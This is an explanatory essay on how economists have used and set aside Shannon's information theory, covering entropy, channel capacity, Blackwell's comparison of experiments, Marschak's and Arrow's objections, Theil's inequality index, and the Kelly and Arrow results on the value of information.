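# Information theory in economics: entropy, channel capacity and information cost in models of decision-making

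## What Shannon's theory measures and what economists mean by information

Information theory is the mathematics of how much uncertainty a message removes and how fast messages can travel over an unreliable line. Claude Shannon founded it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper in the Bell telephone companies' technical journal, and engineers have used it ever since to design telephone, radio and data links. Economists considered it in the 1950s and 1960s but mostly did not use it. Christopher Sims brought it back into economics with papers in 1998 and 2003 that used Shannon's mathematics to describe people who cannot take in all the information in front of them. Models of pricing, saving, investing and hiring now use it. How much it adds to theories of human decision-making is still disputed, partly because Shannon and the economists used the word "information" for different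 things.

### Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy

Shannon put meaning aside at the outset. Messages usually mean something, but these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer has to build a line that will carry any message the sender might choose, so what counts is the set of possible messages and the probability of each. The uncertainty in such a set is its entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

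H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. An event with odds of nine to one has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on the likelier outcome will usually be right. A certainty has none. With natural logarithms in place of logarithms to base 2 the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

The formula above is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three requirements Shannon set. The measure must change smoothly with the probabilities, rise with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and give the same total however a choice is split into stages. Suppose, for example, that three outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Picking one of them in a single step must involve as much uncertainty as tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, choosing between two outcomes at odds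 of two to one. Both routes come to 1.46 bits. Shannon did not rely on this result, however. He wrote that the real justification for his definitions would lie in their implications.

Entropy limits how far a sender can shorten a message. Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that gives every letter the same length needs two binary digits per letter. Shannon's code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which averages 1.75 digits per letter, equal to the entropy of the source in bits. No code that lets the receiver recover every letter has a shorter average length.

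A signal rarely removes all the uncertainty about the thing it reports on. Write H(X|Y) for the entropy that remains in X, on average, once someone has seen Y. Mutual information is the expected fall:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990 bits a second. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a line that garbles half its digits, even though the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

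Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If an event really has odds of nine to one and a sender builds a code for a fair coin, the mistake costs 0.53 extra binary digits per event. With the roles swapped the figure is 0.74, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Relative entropy also governs how fast evidence piles up: QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture in an online economics course, notes that the log of the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses drifts, as observations come in, at a rate equal to a relative entropy. And mutual information is itself an average of relative entropies, namely of the beliefs people hold after a signal from the beliefs they held before it. (Shannon used the phrase "relative entropy" for something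 else, the ratio of a source's entropy to the highest it could have with the same symbols.)

### Capacity, coding and delay

A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with given probabilities. The mutual information between the two depends on how often the sender uses each input, and the channel's capacity is the most that the sender can get by choosing those frequencies well:

C = max I(X;Y), over all input probabilities

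Suppose a channel has two symbols and delivers each correctly 80% of the time. The entropy of an event with probability 0.2 is 0.722 bits, so the channel's capacity is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits per use. The sender reaches this capacity by using both symbols equally often.

The coding theorem makes capacity more than a definition. It was already known before 1948 that repetition reduces errors. If a sender transmits each digit five times over the 80% channel and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. But pushing errors towards zero this way takes ever more repetitions, so the rate at which new digits get through also falls towards zero. Shannon proved that this loss of speed is unnecessary. At any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, but no code can do so above capacity. On the 80% channel, a sender therefore needs a little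 over 3.6 uses per message digit, whether the receiver tolerates one error in a hundred or one in a billion.

The proof depends on long sequences. Over a long enough run the noise behaves predictably, and nearly every garbled signal could have come from only a limited number of inputs. Shannon matched messages to long input sequences at random, averaged the error rate over all such matchings, each of which is a code, and showed that the average falls to zero as the sequences grow. At least one code must do as well as the average, though the proof does not show which one. Using long sequences also causes delay, because the sender has to collect a long run of messages before encoding them and the receiver has to wait for a long run of signals before decoding. The delay hardly matters on a telephone line, where electric pulses come very fast, but it later became one of the economist Jacob Marschak's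 reasons for doubting that much could be learned about decisions from capacity.

So far every error has counted the same. In the last part of the paper Shannon dropped that assumption, and the result is now known as rate-distortion theory. Let d(x,y) be the harm done when the truth is x and the receiver ends up with y. It might be the square of the error, or its absolute size, or the share of words that a listener misunderstands. The theory gives the fewest bits needed to keep the average harm below a chosen level D:

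R(D) = min I(X;Y), over all channels with average d(x,y) no greater than D

The modeller chooses d, so some mistakes can count far more than others. An economist can set d equal to the utility lost by taking the wrong action.

*A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour* (2020) gives an example that suits Shannon's theory well. A lecturer reads out the answers to a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and the students must then sit the exam from memory. Perfect recall takes 2 bits per question if the four options are equally likely. A student who can store only 1 bit per question could memorise half the answers and guess the rest, for an average score of 62.5%. Storing a compressed and slightly wrong version of the whole list can raise the score to about 81% in a long exam. That is the most a memory of that size allows, but few students could work out such a code in their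 heads. The same caution applies to most uses of Shannon's theorems on people.

### Signals and decisions

Economists start instead with the person who has to act. An example in Marschak (1968), *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding*, contains all the basic parts of their model. A traveller must decide on Thursday night whether to fly on Saturday. The state is the unknown fact on which the outcome depends, in this case whether Saturday's weather will be good or deadly. The two possible actions are to fly or to stay. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with the highest for surviving and making an appointment, the next highest for surviving and missing it, and the lowest for death. The traveller's prior, the probability given to each state before any news, is 10% for deadly weather.

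The hotel has a barometer. In good weather it shows high pressure 80% of the time, and before deadly weather it shows low pressure 80% of the time. These probabilities make up a signal structure (statisticians call it an experiment), which gives the probability of each signal in each state. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior to give a posterior, the probability of each state after the signal. A low reading raises the probability of deadly weather from 10% to 31%, and a high reading lowers it to under 3%. The traveller then picks the action with the higher expected utility.

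The value of information is the gain in expected utility from being able to act on the signal:

V = E[ maxₐ E(u | signal) ] − maxₐ E(u)

Suppose a traveller loses 1 unit of utility by missing an appointment and 10 by dying. Without a barometer, flying and staying both have an expected loss of 1. If the traveller flies only on a high reading, there is a 26% chance of missing the appointment and a 2% chance of dying. The expected loss falls to 0.46, so the barometer is worth 0.54 units of utility.

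A second instrument is right only 60% of the time in either kind of weather. A third always shows high pressure before good weather, but shows high or low pressure with equal probability before deadly weather. The table gives the mutual information between reading and weather for all three instruments, and their value to travellers who differ only in how they weigh death against a missed appointment.

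| Barometer (% right in good / deadly weather) | Mutual information, bits | Value if death is 5 times as bad | Value if 10 times as bad | Value if 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 80 / 80 | 0.105 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 100 / 50 | 0.186 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |

The last column is for someone who thinks death is fifty times as bad as a missed appointment. That person stays at home whatever the instrument shows, and a signal that never changes an action has no value, however many bits it carries.

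The 60/60 barometer does not beat the 80/80 one in any column, and no choice of prior or utilities would change that. The owner of the 80/80 barometer can turn it into the worse one by reversing a third of its readings at random, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and can therefore achieve anything a traveller with the worse one can. Degrading an experiment in this way is called garbling. Building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, the statistician David Blackwell showed in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that a garbled experiment is never better than the original for any decision-maker. For two states, he also showed that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, the second must be a garbling of the first. He did not yet know whether this held for more than two states, but he proved that it does in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953),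 which also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. The resulting ranking is called the Blackwell order.

The order cannot rank many pairs of signals, including the 80/80 and 100/50 barometers. A low reading on the 100/50 barometer proves that the weather is deadly, and no reshuffling of the 80/80 barometer's readings can make them conclusive. But the 100/50 barometer fails to warn of deadly weather half the time, and the 80/80 barometer only a fifth of the time, so which is better depends on the user. Marschak calculated that if the prior probability of deadly weather is 10%, the 80/80 barometer is the better choice as long as missing the appointment is less than one-seventh as bad as death.

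Mutual information, by contrast, ranks all signal structures once there is a prior, because it gives each one a number. The statistician Lindley proposed measuring experiments this way in 1956, for research that aims to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. The *Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour* likewise presents the expected fall in entropy as a natural way to extend Blackwell's partial ranking to a complete one. The extension never contradicts Blackwell's ranking, because a garbled signal never carries more mutual information than its source. But where Blackwell's ranking leaves two signals unordered, particular users may have good reason to prefer the one with fewer bits. At a 10% prior the 100/50 barometer carries nearly twice as many bits as the other barometer, yet the traveller in the table's fourth column is better off with the other one. At a 90% prior the ranking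 by bits reverses, with 0.093 bits for the 100/50 barometer and 0.105 for the other.

A signal that carries more bits than another at every prior can still be worse for a particular decision, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. Suppose a barometer shows the true weather half the time and otherwise goes blank. It carries more bits than the 80/80 barometer whatever the prior. Yet when good and bad weather are equally likely, a person who only has to guess the weather will be right 75% of the time with the barometer that goes blank and 80% of the time with the other. A third form of Blackwell's theorem, described by QuantEcon, explains why. One signal ranks above another only if it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much on *every* concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one of infinitely many such measures, and each decision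 problem has its own measure.

### Scarce attention

Marschak's traveller reads the barometer without effort and applies Bayes' rule without error. Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents whose ability to gather or process information is limited. Herbert Simon, the economist most closely associated with the idea, said in a 1971 lecture that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reprints some of his argument. Simon held that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, and he suggested to friends that they recalculate the price of their newspaper to include the cost of reading it. He also described a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought faster printers, apparently without anyone asking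 whether the officials or the minister could read any faster.

Simon's point is about scarcity, and economists can analyze a scarce resource once they can measure it. In Simon's newspaper example, the unit is readers' time. Shannon's theory offers another unit, and Sims and those who followed him have mostly used the theory this way. In the standard model, set out in *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a person chooses what to learn and incurs an information cost of λ·I(X;Y), where λ is the utility given up per nat.

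The question here is whether bits measure what it costs a person to take in information, whereas the table of barometers concerned whether they measure what information is worth to the person who has it. Shannon studied a third quantity, how much information can pass from one party to another over a given line. Economists meet that problem too whenever a manager instructs a subordinate or a firm divides its decisions among several people. The three quantities can differ widely for the same message. A weather report may save a life, take a second to read, and use a negligible part of the capacity of the telephone line that carries it. When Marschak and Kenneth Arrow judged that economics had little use for Shannon's measure, they were thinking mainly of worth, whereas Sims's theory is about cost.

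## The written record: why economists set information theory aside

Few economists considered Shannon's theory for longer than Jacob Marschak. According to the memoir *Jacob Marschak*, he directed the Cowles Commission, a centre of mathematical economics in Chicago, from 1943 to 1948. He then spent about twenty years on the economics of information. In 1954, 1959 and 1967 he asked whether entropy could serve as the economist's measure of information, and each time he concluded that in general it could not.

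Marschak's reason for setting Shannon's measure aside hardly changed. In the 1954 version, which Oomes (1998) quotes in *Information, Computation, and Complexity in Economics*, he argued that the value of an inquiry depends on the probabilities of the states and on the payoff from each action in each state, while Shannon's quantity depends only on the probabilities, so the two need not agree. In 1959 he repeated the point to engineers, economists and mathematicians at the opening of a data-processing centre in Los Angeles, and warned the engineers that an economist's concern with needs and tastes "makes him a nuisance". By then J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs had described a gambler for whom the value of a line carrying tips does equal Shannon's rate. Marschak replied that this gambler was behaving like someone with a logarithmic utility function, which is a special case.

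### The dress and the stock price

The best-known form of the argument comes from Marschak's Ely Lecture to the American Economic Association in December 1967. A bride may or may not wear a mini-dress, and her dress may or may not be white. If the four combinations are equally likely, it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which will occur, so the answer carries 2 bits. A stock is as likely to rise as to fall, and an investor who guesses wrong will lose a fortune. Finding out which will happen takes only one question, so the answer carries 1 bit. Anyone who could buy either answer for the same fee would ask about the stock, even though that answer carries fewer bits.

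Marschak argued that bits measure neither the worth of information nor the cost of producing it. The cost of a sample survey, for instance, depends on how many people the surveyors question. Bits do measure the cost of sending an answer down a wire once somebody has it. He compared this with freight. Whiskey and gasoline differ greatly in what they cost to make and in what people will pay for them, but a gallon of either costs about the same to carry a mile.

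A few months later Marschak (1968), in *Efficient Choice of Information Services*, put a calculation behind the claim about cost. Suppose a statistician knows that the mean of some quantity is either +0.1 or −0.1, that single observations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, and that the sign of a sample's average is the best guide to which mean is the true one. To be right with probability p, the statistician needs a sample of

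n = 100 · [F⁻¹(p)]²

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equally likely beforehand, the result carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Marschak saw no transparent relation between the two expressions.

For weak signals, bits track the cost of information better than he allowed. An accuracy of 60% takes about 6 observations and yields 0.029 bits, or 221 observations per bit. At 80% the figure is 255 per bit, so cost rises roughly in step with bits. Near certainty, cost rises much faster. An accuracy of 99% takes 541 observations and 99.9% takes 955, but the extra 414 observations add only 0.07 bits. A signal about two equally likely states can carry at most 1 bit, while the required sample grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. A fixed price per bit therefore greatly understates the cost of near-certainty for anyone who pays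 by the observation.

The Ely Lecture also lists what engineers leave out. They assume that the sender knows the facts exactly, so errors can arise only in transmission, and they treat deciding as the same thing as decoding. They add up advantages and disadvantages as if all of them could be converted into dollars, though Marschak thought this forgivable because statisticians do it too. Most of them also count every error as equally bad, whether the receiver mistakes an inch for a mile or a colon for a semicolon.

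Shannon's rate-distortion theory had already answered this complaint about errors in 1948. Marschak mentioned that theory in a footnote to the lecture. In his May 1968 paper, he dated the idea to 1959 and thanked a professor in San Diego for the reference. In *Economics of Information Systems*, Marschak (1969) called Shannon's error measure "utility itself", though one limited to the actions and events that arise in communication. So for most of the time he was forming his view of information theory, he seems to have judged it without the part closest to economics.

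Marschak's objection about delay has lasted better. Waiting to fill a long block of data before encoding it is harmless when the whole record already exists and needs only to be sent, as with a list of the day's closing prices, but it is ruinous for a firm that must react to prices as they change. Today's stock market report, as Marschak put it, is almost useless two days later. He saw no use for capacity outside the transmission of stored records, except in fields such as acoustics, where events follow one another much faster than the decisions that depend on them. Later economists have mostly avoided this difficulty by giving the decision-maker a cost that depends directly on mutual information, without supposing that anyone encodes anything in blocks.

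Marschak did accept bits as a useful measure in the study of mass communication. A newspaper page costs the same to print whether it carries weddings or share prices, and one edition for all readers is cheaper per bit than a separate edition for each taste. He thought a theory that minimises errors regardless of which ones matter to whom might be "exactly what one needs" for such large markets.

### Arrow's suggestion about cost

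In May 1973, Kenneth Arrow gave a lecture to the Federation of Swedish Industries titled *Information and Economic Behavior* (Arrow 1973). Like Marschak, he rejected Shannon's measure because it gives no weight to value. By that measure, a large manufacturer who thinks a price rise and a price fall equally likely, and then learns which it will be, receives no more information than someone who watches a coin land. Arrow added that the measure "may however be a useful measure of the cost of acquiring information". He did not develop the remark, and in the next sentence turned to information as a general name for a class of goods that economists had neglected. For the rest of the lecture he used the statisticians' model of signals and posteriors, which does not require measuring the quantity of information.

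Arrow's remark is in tension with Marschak's view that bits do not track the cost of producing data, but Arrow did not specify whose cost he meant. If he meant the cost to a surveyor or a laboratory, the sampling example suggests that Marschak was right at high levels of accuracy. If he meant the cost to someone reading an existing report, acquiring information seems much more like transmitting it, with the reader as the channel, and bits are a more plausible measure of the cost.

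Marschak had the materials for this second reading. In the Ely Lecture he quoted the psychologist George Miller, who thought that man was less a channel than a bottleneck, and he joked about his own low transmitting capacity and his listeners' limited memory. But he used Miller's figures to ask which tasks firms should give to people and which to machines, not how people with so little capacity would choose what to notice. He also knew of evidence that a count of bits would not capture human effort. People read a vertical scale more slowly than a horizontal one with equally fine markings, and they sometimes find it easier to identify a thing by two of its dimensions than by one. His 1969 paper has a section on costs that are linear in channel capacity, next to one on the cost of sampling, so he had at least considered something like Arrow's suggestion before Arrow made it.

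After that, economists made little use of the idea until Sims's 1998 paper, twenty-five years after the Swedish lecture. There was some interest at the edges of the discipline. Langlois and Garrouste (1996), in *Cognition, Redundancy, and Learning in Organizations*, describe students of organisations as long fascinated by cybernetics (the general study of control and communication in machines and animals) and by the mathematical theory of information. Economists in general still held the old view. Oomes quotes a 1994 footnote in which Partha Dasgupta and Paul David wrote that Shannon's measure "has been found unsuitable for application in economics". As Oomes quotes it, the footnote does not distinguish the value of information from its cost, although Arrow had done so two decades earlier.

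### Why the suggestion found no takers

The argument about value only partly explains why economists ignored a measure of information's cost. Another reason is that they were using the word "information" for other problems. Arrow named Marschak and George Stigler, who studied how buyers search for a low price, as the initiators of the new economics of information, followed by Roy Radner, Jack Hirshleifer, Michael Spence and others. The study of asymmetric information, in which one party to a bargain knows something that the other does not, came to dominate the field. In George Akerlof's example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound, and the buyer cannot tell. The seller's advantage is at most 1 bit, whether the car would sell for $500 or $50,000, and that number does not help predict whether buyers' suspicions will drive good cars off the market.

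David Kreps's 1990 microeconomics textbook, quoted by Mirowski (2016) in *Information in Economics*, gives the field's vocabulary as moral hazard, adverse selection, hidden action, hidden information, signalling and screening. These terms name situations in which one party knows or does something that another cannot observe, and ways of coping with them. None of the terms comes from Shannon. Kreps advises readers to look past the labels and ask "who knows what when". Oomes reports that in 1976 the American Economic Association added the words "and information" to the heading "Economics of uncertainty" in its index of journals. In 2001 Akerlof, Spence and Joseph Stiglitz won the Nobel prize for their work on markets in which one party knows something that another cannot observe. Their work dealt with insurance, credit and hiring without using a unit of information.

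Marschak rejected entropy in 1954, seven years before Stigler's paper on search, when there was hardly any economics of information for it to compete with. The success of the later work therefore explains little about his rejection, though it helps to explain why so few people came back to the question.

Shannon's own caution may have put some economists off. *TMI*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, describes the fashion for information theory in the early 1950s, when *Fortune* magazine introduced it to readers alongside relativity and quantum theory, and invoking it was often an easy way to get research money. The fashion reached economics too. Samuel Bagno presented a paper at the 1955 radio engineers' convention that treated money as a communication channel, and a Toronto student wrote a bachelor's essay based on it. According to the web page *Papers relating to Economics*, which reproduces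 Bagno's paper, the approach implies that a closed economy can hold steady only with permanent inflation and a permanent government deficit.

In 1956 Shannon responded to the fashion for information theory with an editorial of fewer than 600 words called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that the theory's results were aimed in a specific direction "not necessarily relevant to such fields as psychology, economics, and other social sciences". Later writers often repeat that line, including Noll in *Claude E. Shannon*. But in the passage that *TMI* reprints, Shannon went on to say that he expected many of the concepts to prove useful in those fields, and that some results were already promising. He objected to translating words from one subject to another without the slow work of forming and testing hypotheses. Marschak found it remarkable that Shannon had limited his theorems to communication, but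 he had made his own case against the bit two years before the editorial.

Other social scientists lost interest too. Mirowski (2007), in *The Mirage of An Economics of Knowledge*, finds that explicit use of Shannon's theory had disappeared from the theoretical journals of most American social sciences by the 1970s. Marschak's reasoning about payoffs is very unlikely to have been decisive in all of these fields, so at least some of the decline in economics was probably part of a wider reaction against the enthusiasm of the 1950s.

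Mirowski also offers an explanation particular to economics, which is that after the war economists wanted to talk about information while changing their theory as little as possible. They first treated it as one more good that people buy and sell, so they did not have to explain how people think. Shannon's bit made this approach scientifically respectable, but according to Mirowski no advocate of such models measured the good in bits or modeled anyone as having a channel with a fixed capacity and a source of noise. After 1965 economists quickly adopted Blackwell's approach, which fitted into expected utility and game theory.

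The explanation based on Blackwell is persuasive, because his signal structures deal directly with the value of information, and Arrow chose the same framework in the lecture where he rejected Shannon's measure. It is harder to believe that Shannon's prestige did much to turn information into a commodity. Marschak and Arrow both thought of information as something people pay for, and they rejected his measure because they could not use it to work out what anyone would pay.

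Oomes also blames the commodity view for leading economists to judge the measure by its usefulness as a guide to price. Her remedy came from computer science, where one well-known definition of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length is closely related to entropy. By the 1990s some economists were proving that certain problems of choice are too hard for any computer. In her view, they had therefore been applying information theory, mostly without knowing it. This argument conflates two kinds of complexity. Results about the difficulty of choosing concern whether a computation can finish and how many steps it takes. Finding the best of n items takes about n steps, and ranking them all takes about n ln n. These figures count steps, not program length or bits in Shannon's sense. Oomes concluded that economists should seriously reconsider the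 theory. They soon did, but through work on attention rather than computer science.

A simpler explanation fits the record at least as well. Economists in the 1970s had little use for a cost of *absorbing* information, because the people in their models applied Bayes' rule without effort. The firms that Arrow described pay for engineering and market research, at a price that depends on the item and not on how much they use it. That was enough for him to show that large firms have an advantage in gathering information. A unit like the bit becomes useful only if one assumes that reading the research is costly too. Herbert Simon was arguing by 1971 that it is, but he did not supply the kind of optimising model that most economists wanted.

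### Theil's indices

One piece of Shannon's mathematics did find steady use. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil proposed in *Economics and Information Theory* (1967) that economists measure inequality with it. If person i among n people receives a share sᵢ of all income, Theil's index is

T = Σ sᵢ log(n·sᵢ) = log n − H(s)

where H(s) is the entropy of the shares. This is the relative entropy of the income shares from equal shares. It is zero when everyone has the same income, and it reaches log n when one person has everything. Suppose four people receive 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the total, the same fractions as in Shannon's four-letter code. The entropy is 1.75 bits, the maximum for four people is 2, and the index is 0.25 bits. (Economists normally use natural logarithms, which would make it 0.173.)

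The index is attractive because it splits neatly into parts, a property that follows from Shannon's requirement about choices made in stages. If the two richer people live in one region and the two poorer in another, inequality between the regions accounts for 0.189 bits. Inequality inside the richer region, weighted by its three-quarters share of income, accounts for 0.061 bits, and the poorer region adds nothing because its two inhabitants earn the same. The parts add up to exactly 0.25 bits. The Gini coefficient, the most common measure of inequality, does not in general split this way, so studies of inequality between and within countries often use Theil's index.

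The same arithmetic measures how concentrated an industry is. Four firms with the market shares above have an entropy of 1.75 bits, and 2 to the power 1.75 is about 3.4, so the industry is as concentrated as one with 3.4 firms of equal size.

Theil knew the communication side of the theory well. Oomes quotes his remark that uncertainty before a message arrives and the information expected from it are "two sides of the same coin". His index can be explained in similar terms, as a question about who received a randomly chosen dollar of national income, though nobody actually picks the dollar or acts differently on learning the answer. The shares describe a population, not a person's beliefs, and the formula contains neither an action nor a payoff. Amartya Sen complained in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) that the formula was arbitrary and had little intuitive meaning as a measure of inequality,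 which is a fair criticism of an index whose form comes from a theory about something else. Theil's indices show that entropy is a convenient way to describe how unevenly a total is divided, but they don't show whether it has anything to do with how people decide.

### How neglected the theory is now

Economists can fairly be said to have neglected information theory between Arrow's lecture and Sims's first paper, but they no longer neglect mutual information. *Rational Inattention*, a survey by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, appeared in 2023 in the American Economic Association's *Journal of Economic Literature*, which reviews subjects that already have a substantial body of research.

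Citations of Marschak's 1959 lecture, *Remarks on the Economics of Information*, point the same way, though the count is small. The bibliographic database IDEAS lists fifteen works that cite it, excluding multiple versions of the same paper. Five appeared between 1969 and 2006, and ten have appeared since 2010. One of the ten is an article on entropy and the value of information for investors by Antonio Cabrales, Olivier Gossner and Roberto Serrano, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013. Another, by Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz, is about the cost of information. The count probably exaggerates the revival, because such databases cover recent work better than older work and, judging by their titles, several of the ten have little to do with entropy.

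Teaching has changed more slowly. *Microeconomic Theory* (1995) by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, for many years the standard text for first-year doctoral students, has a chapter on adverse selection, signalling and screening and another on hidden action, but none on entropy or channels. Students can find some of the material elsewhere, such as in QuantEcon's online lecture on Blackwell's theorem. A student can still complete a doctorate in economics without encountering Shannon's theory, but would find it much harder to avoid Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

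Economists have adopted a small part of the information theory that engineers study. They now use entropy and mutual information to model the cost of attention, and relative entropy to measure how far one set of beliefs is from another. Many of their models are built on the optimisation problem of rate-distortion theory, with utility in place of Shannon's error measure. A constant cost per unit of information is more common in economics than capacity in the strict sense, which is a fixed limit on the rate of learning. Economists have hardly used codes at all, and they have mostly not used the coding theorem, the trade-off between delay and error, or the later theory of networks with many senders and receivers, even though a firm seems to be such a network.

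The missing theorems make the bit a natural unit for an engineer because they show that two sources with the same entropy per symbol place the same demand on a telephone line. No such theorem connects bits with the effort of a person who reads one barometer once. An economist who makes the cost of information proportional to the number of bits is therefore making an assumption about people, which needs support from experiments or from a more basic principle about how people learn.

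## Theorems on what a bit of information is worth

Marschak argued that bits do not generally measure the worth of information, but he allowed for exceptions, and several theorems identify them. Most concern someone who can bet or invest any amount and who has, or behaves as if they had, logarithmic utility.

### Kelly's gambler

By the 1950s some engineers were using Shannon's rate to judge systems that could not use a code, for example by designing radar detectors to maximise it. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, thought this unjustified without further analysis. He looked for a real situation in which the rate would matter even without coding, and chose a gambler with a private wire. The gambler receives the result of each game over the wire, possibly with errors, while he can still bet at the original odds.

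Suppose the two teams are equally matched, the bets are at even money, and the tip is right 80% of the time. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his capital on each tip, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run he wins 80% of his bets, so his capital grows at a rate of

G = 0.8 log₂(1 + f) + 0.2 log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. The rate is highest where 0.8/(1 + f) = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.6. A gambler who bets 60% of his capital each time therefore gets

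G = 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 = 0.278

This is the wire's capacity in bits per use. His capital doubles about every 3.6 bets, whereas with a perfect wire it would double with every bet.

Staking everything on each tip gives a higher expected capital. After ten bets the average is 110 times the original sum, but the gambler has an 11% chance of holding 1,024 times that sum and an 89% chance of holding nothing. A gambler who stakes 60% each time and wins eight of the ten bets ends with 6.9 times the original sum. Staking more than about 93% makes capital shrink in the long run, even with tips this good.

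The result also holds for more than two outcomes and for unequal probabilities. Odds are fair if a winning dollar on outcome s, which has probability p(s), returns 1/p(s) dollars. After a signal r, the gambler spreads his whole capital over the outcomes in shares a(s|r), and his growth rate is the average of log₂[a(s|r)/p(s)]. This rate is highest when the shares equal the posterior probabilities, and it then equals the mutual information between signal and outcome. If the odds are not fair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should still bet in proportion to the posterior probabilities and ignore the posted odds, and the signal still adds exactly its mutual information to his growth rate. Kelly found that the formulas lose this simple meaning when the bookmaker takes a cut.

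Mistaken beliefs reduce the growth rate by an amount that is also measured in bits. A gambler who thinks the 80% tip is right 90% of the time will stake 80% of his capital, which will grow at 0.214 bits per bet instead of 0.278. The loss of 0.064 bits equals the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the believed ones.

### Is growth the right aim?

Kelly's gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his capital at every bet, and Marschak argued from this in 1959 that the gambler simply has logarithmic utility. Kelly had already denied this. He used the logarithm because logarithms add over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, because his gains would no longer compound, even though his tastes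 had not changed.

But Kelly conceded that in a game that stops after a known number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune. Paul Samuelson pressed this point for years, notably in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971). A person whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake 15/17 of their wealth, or 88%, on each 80% tip. Someone whose utility is −1/W, where W is wealth, should stake a third. These fractions are the same whether one bet remains or a thousand, so neither person has a reason to move towards Kelly's 60% when the horizon is long.

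A long horizon can even make Kelly's rule look worse. After 100 bets, the gambler who follows Kelly's rule is almost 99% likely to be ahead of the one who stakes 88%. Yet the person with square-root utility values staking 88% as highly as a certain growth of 36% per bet, and following Kelly's rule as highly as a certain growth of 29.6%. Over 100 bets, staking 88% is worth 124 times as much to this person, because it yields enormous sums in the few cases where it comes out ahead.

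Theorems also support the case for maximizing growth. Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who always stake a fixed fraction of their money, and he left the general case open. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman showed that Kelly's rule also outperforms any essentially different strategy in the long run, and that it reaches a distant target in close to the shortest expected time. Samuelson did not dispute such results, but he denied that being almost sure to end up ahead is the same as being better off.

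In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2016) object to expected values themselves. An expected value averages over many parallel gamblers, but a real person has only one life, so Peters and Gell-Mann average growth over time instead. Their method requires a description of how wealth changes, not a utility function. It leads to a logarithmic function of wealth when gains compound and a linear one when they add up, as with the dollar a week. This explains why one person might behave differently in the two games, but it does not answer Samuelson's objection, since it assumes that people want the highest growth rate over time, and someone saving for a house in five years may not.

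Kelly's rule has a better defence that does not depend on tastes. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that when all investors in a market save the same share of their wealth, wealth shifts to those whose bets are closest to the true probabilities, as measured by relative entropy. Kelly's rule may therefore describe who ends up owning most of the wealth, even if few people want to follow it. But as a measure of what information is worth to a given person, Kelly's result holds for people with logarithmic utility and for those who care only about long-run growth.

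### Arrow's investor

In *The Value of and Demand for Information* (1971), Arrow dispensed with long runs and considered a single investment. Each security pays out in one state only, returning r(s) dollars per dollar invested if state s occurs. An investor with wealth W and logarithmic utility puts a share a(s) of it into each security. Without information the best shares equal the probabilities, and expected utility is

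log W + Σ p(s) log p(s) + Σ p(s) log r(s)

An investor who knows the state puts everything into the security that will pay, and before learning the state can expect

log W + Σ p(s) log r(s)

The returns are the same in both expressions, so they cancel. The gain from perfect information is −Σ p(s) log p(s), the entropy of the states.

Arrow also proved a converse, that no other utility function makes the value of perfect information independent of the returns. Suppose the return in one state rises by 1%. The informed investor has everything in that state's security, while the uninformed investor has only part of their wealth there. The value of information stays the same only if the rise adds the same utility for both, so a 1% gain must add the same utility at both levels of wealth. The uninformed investor's share in a security can be anything between nothing and everything, depending on the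 probabilities, so this condition must hold at all levels of wealth, and only the logarithm satisfies it.

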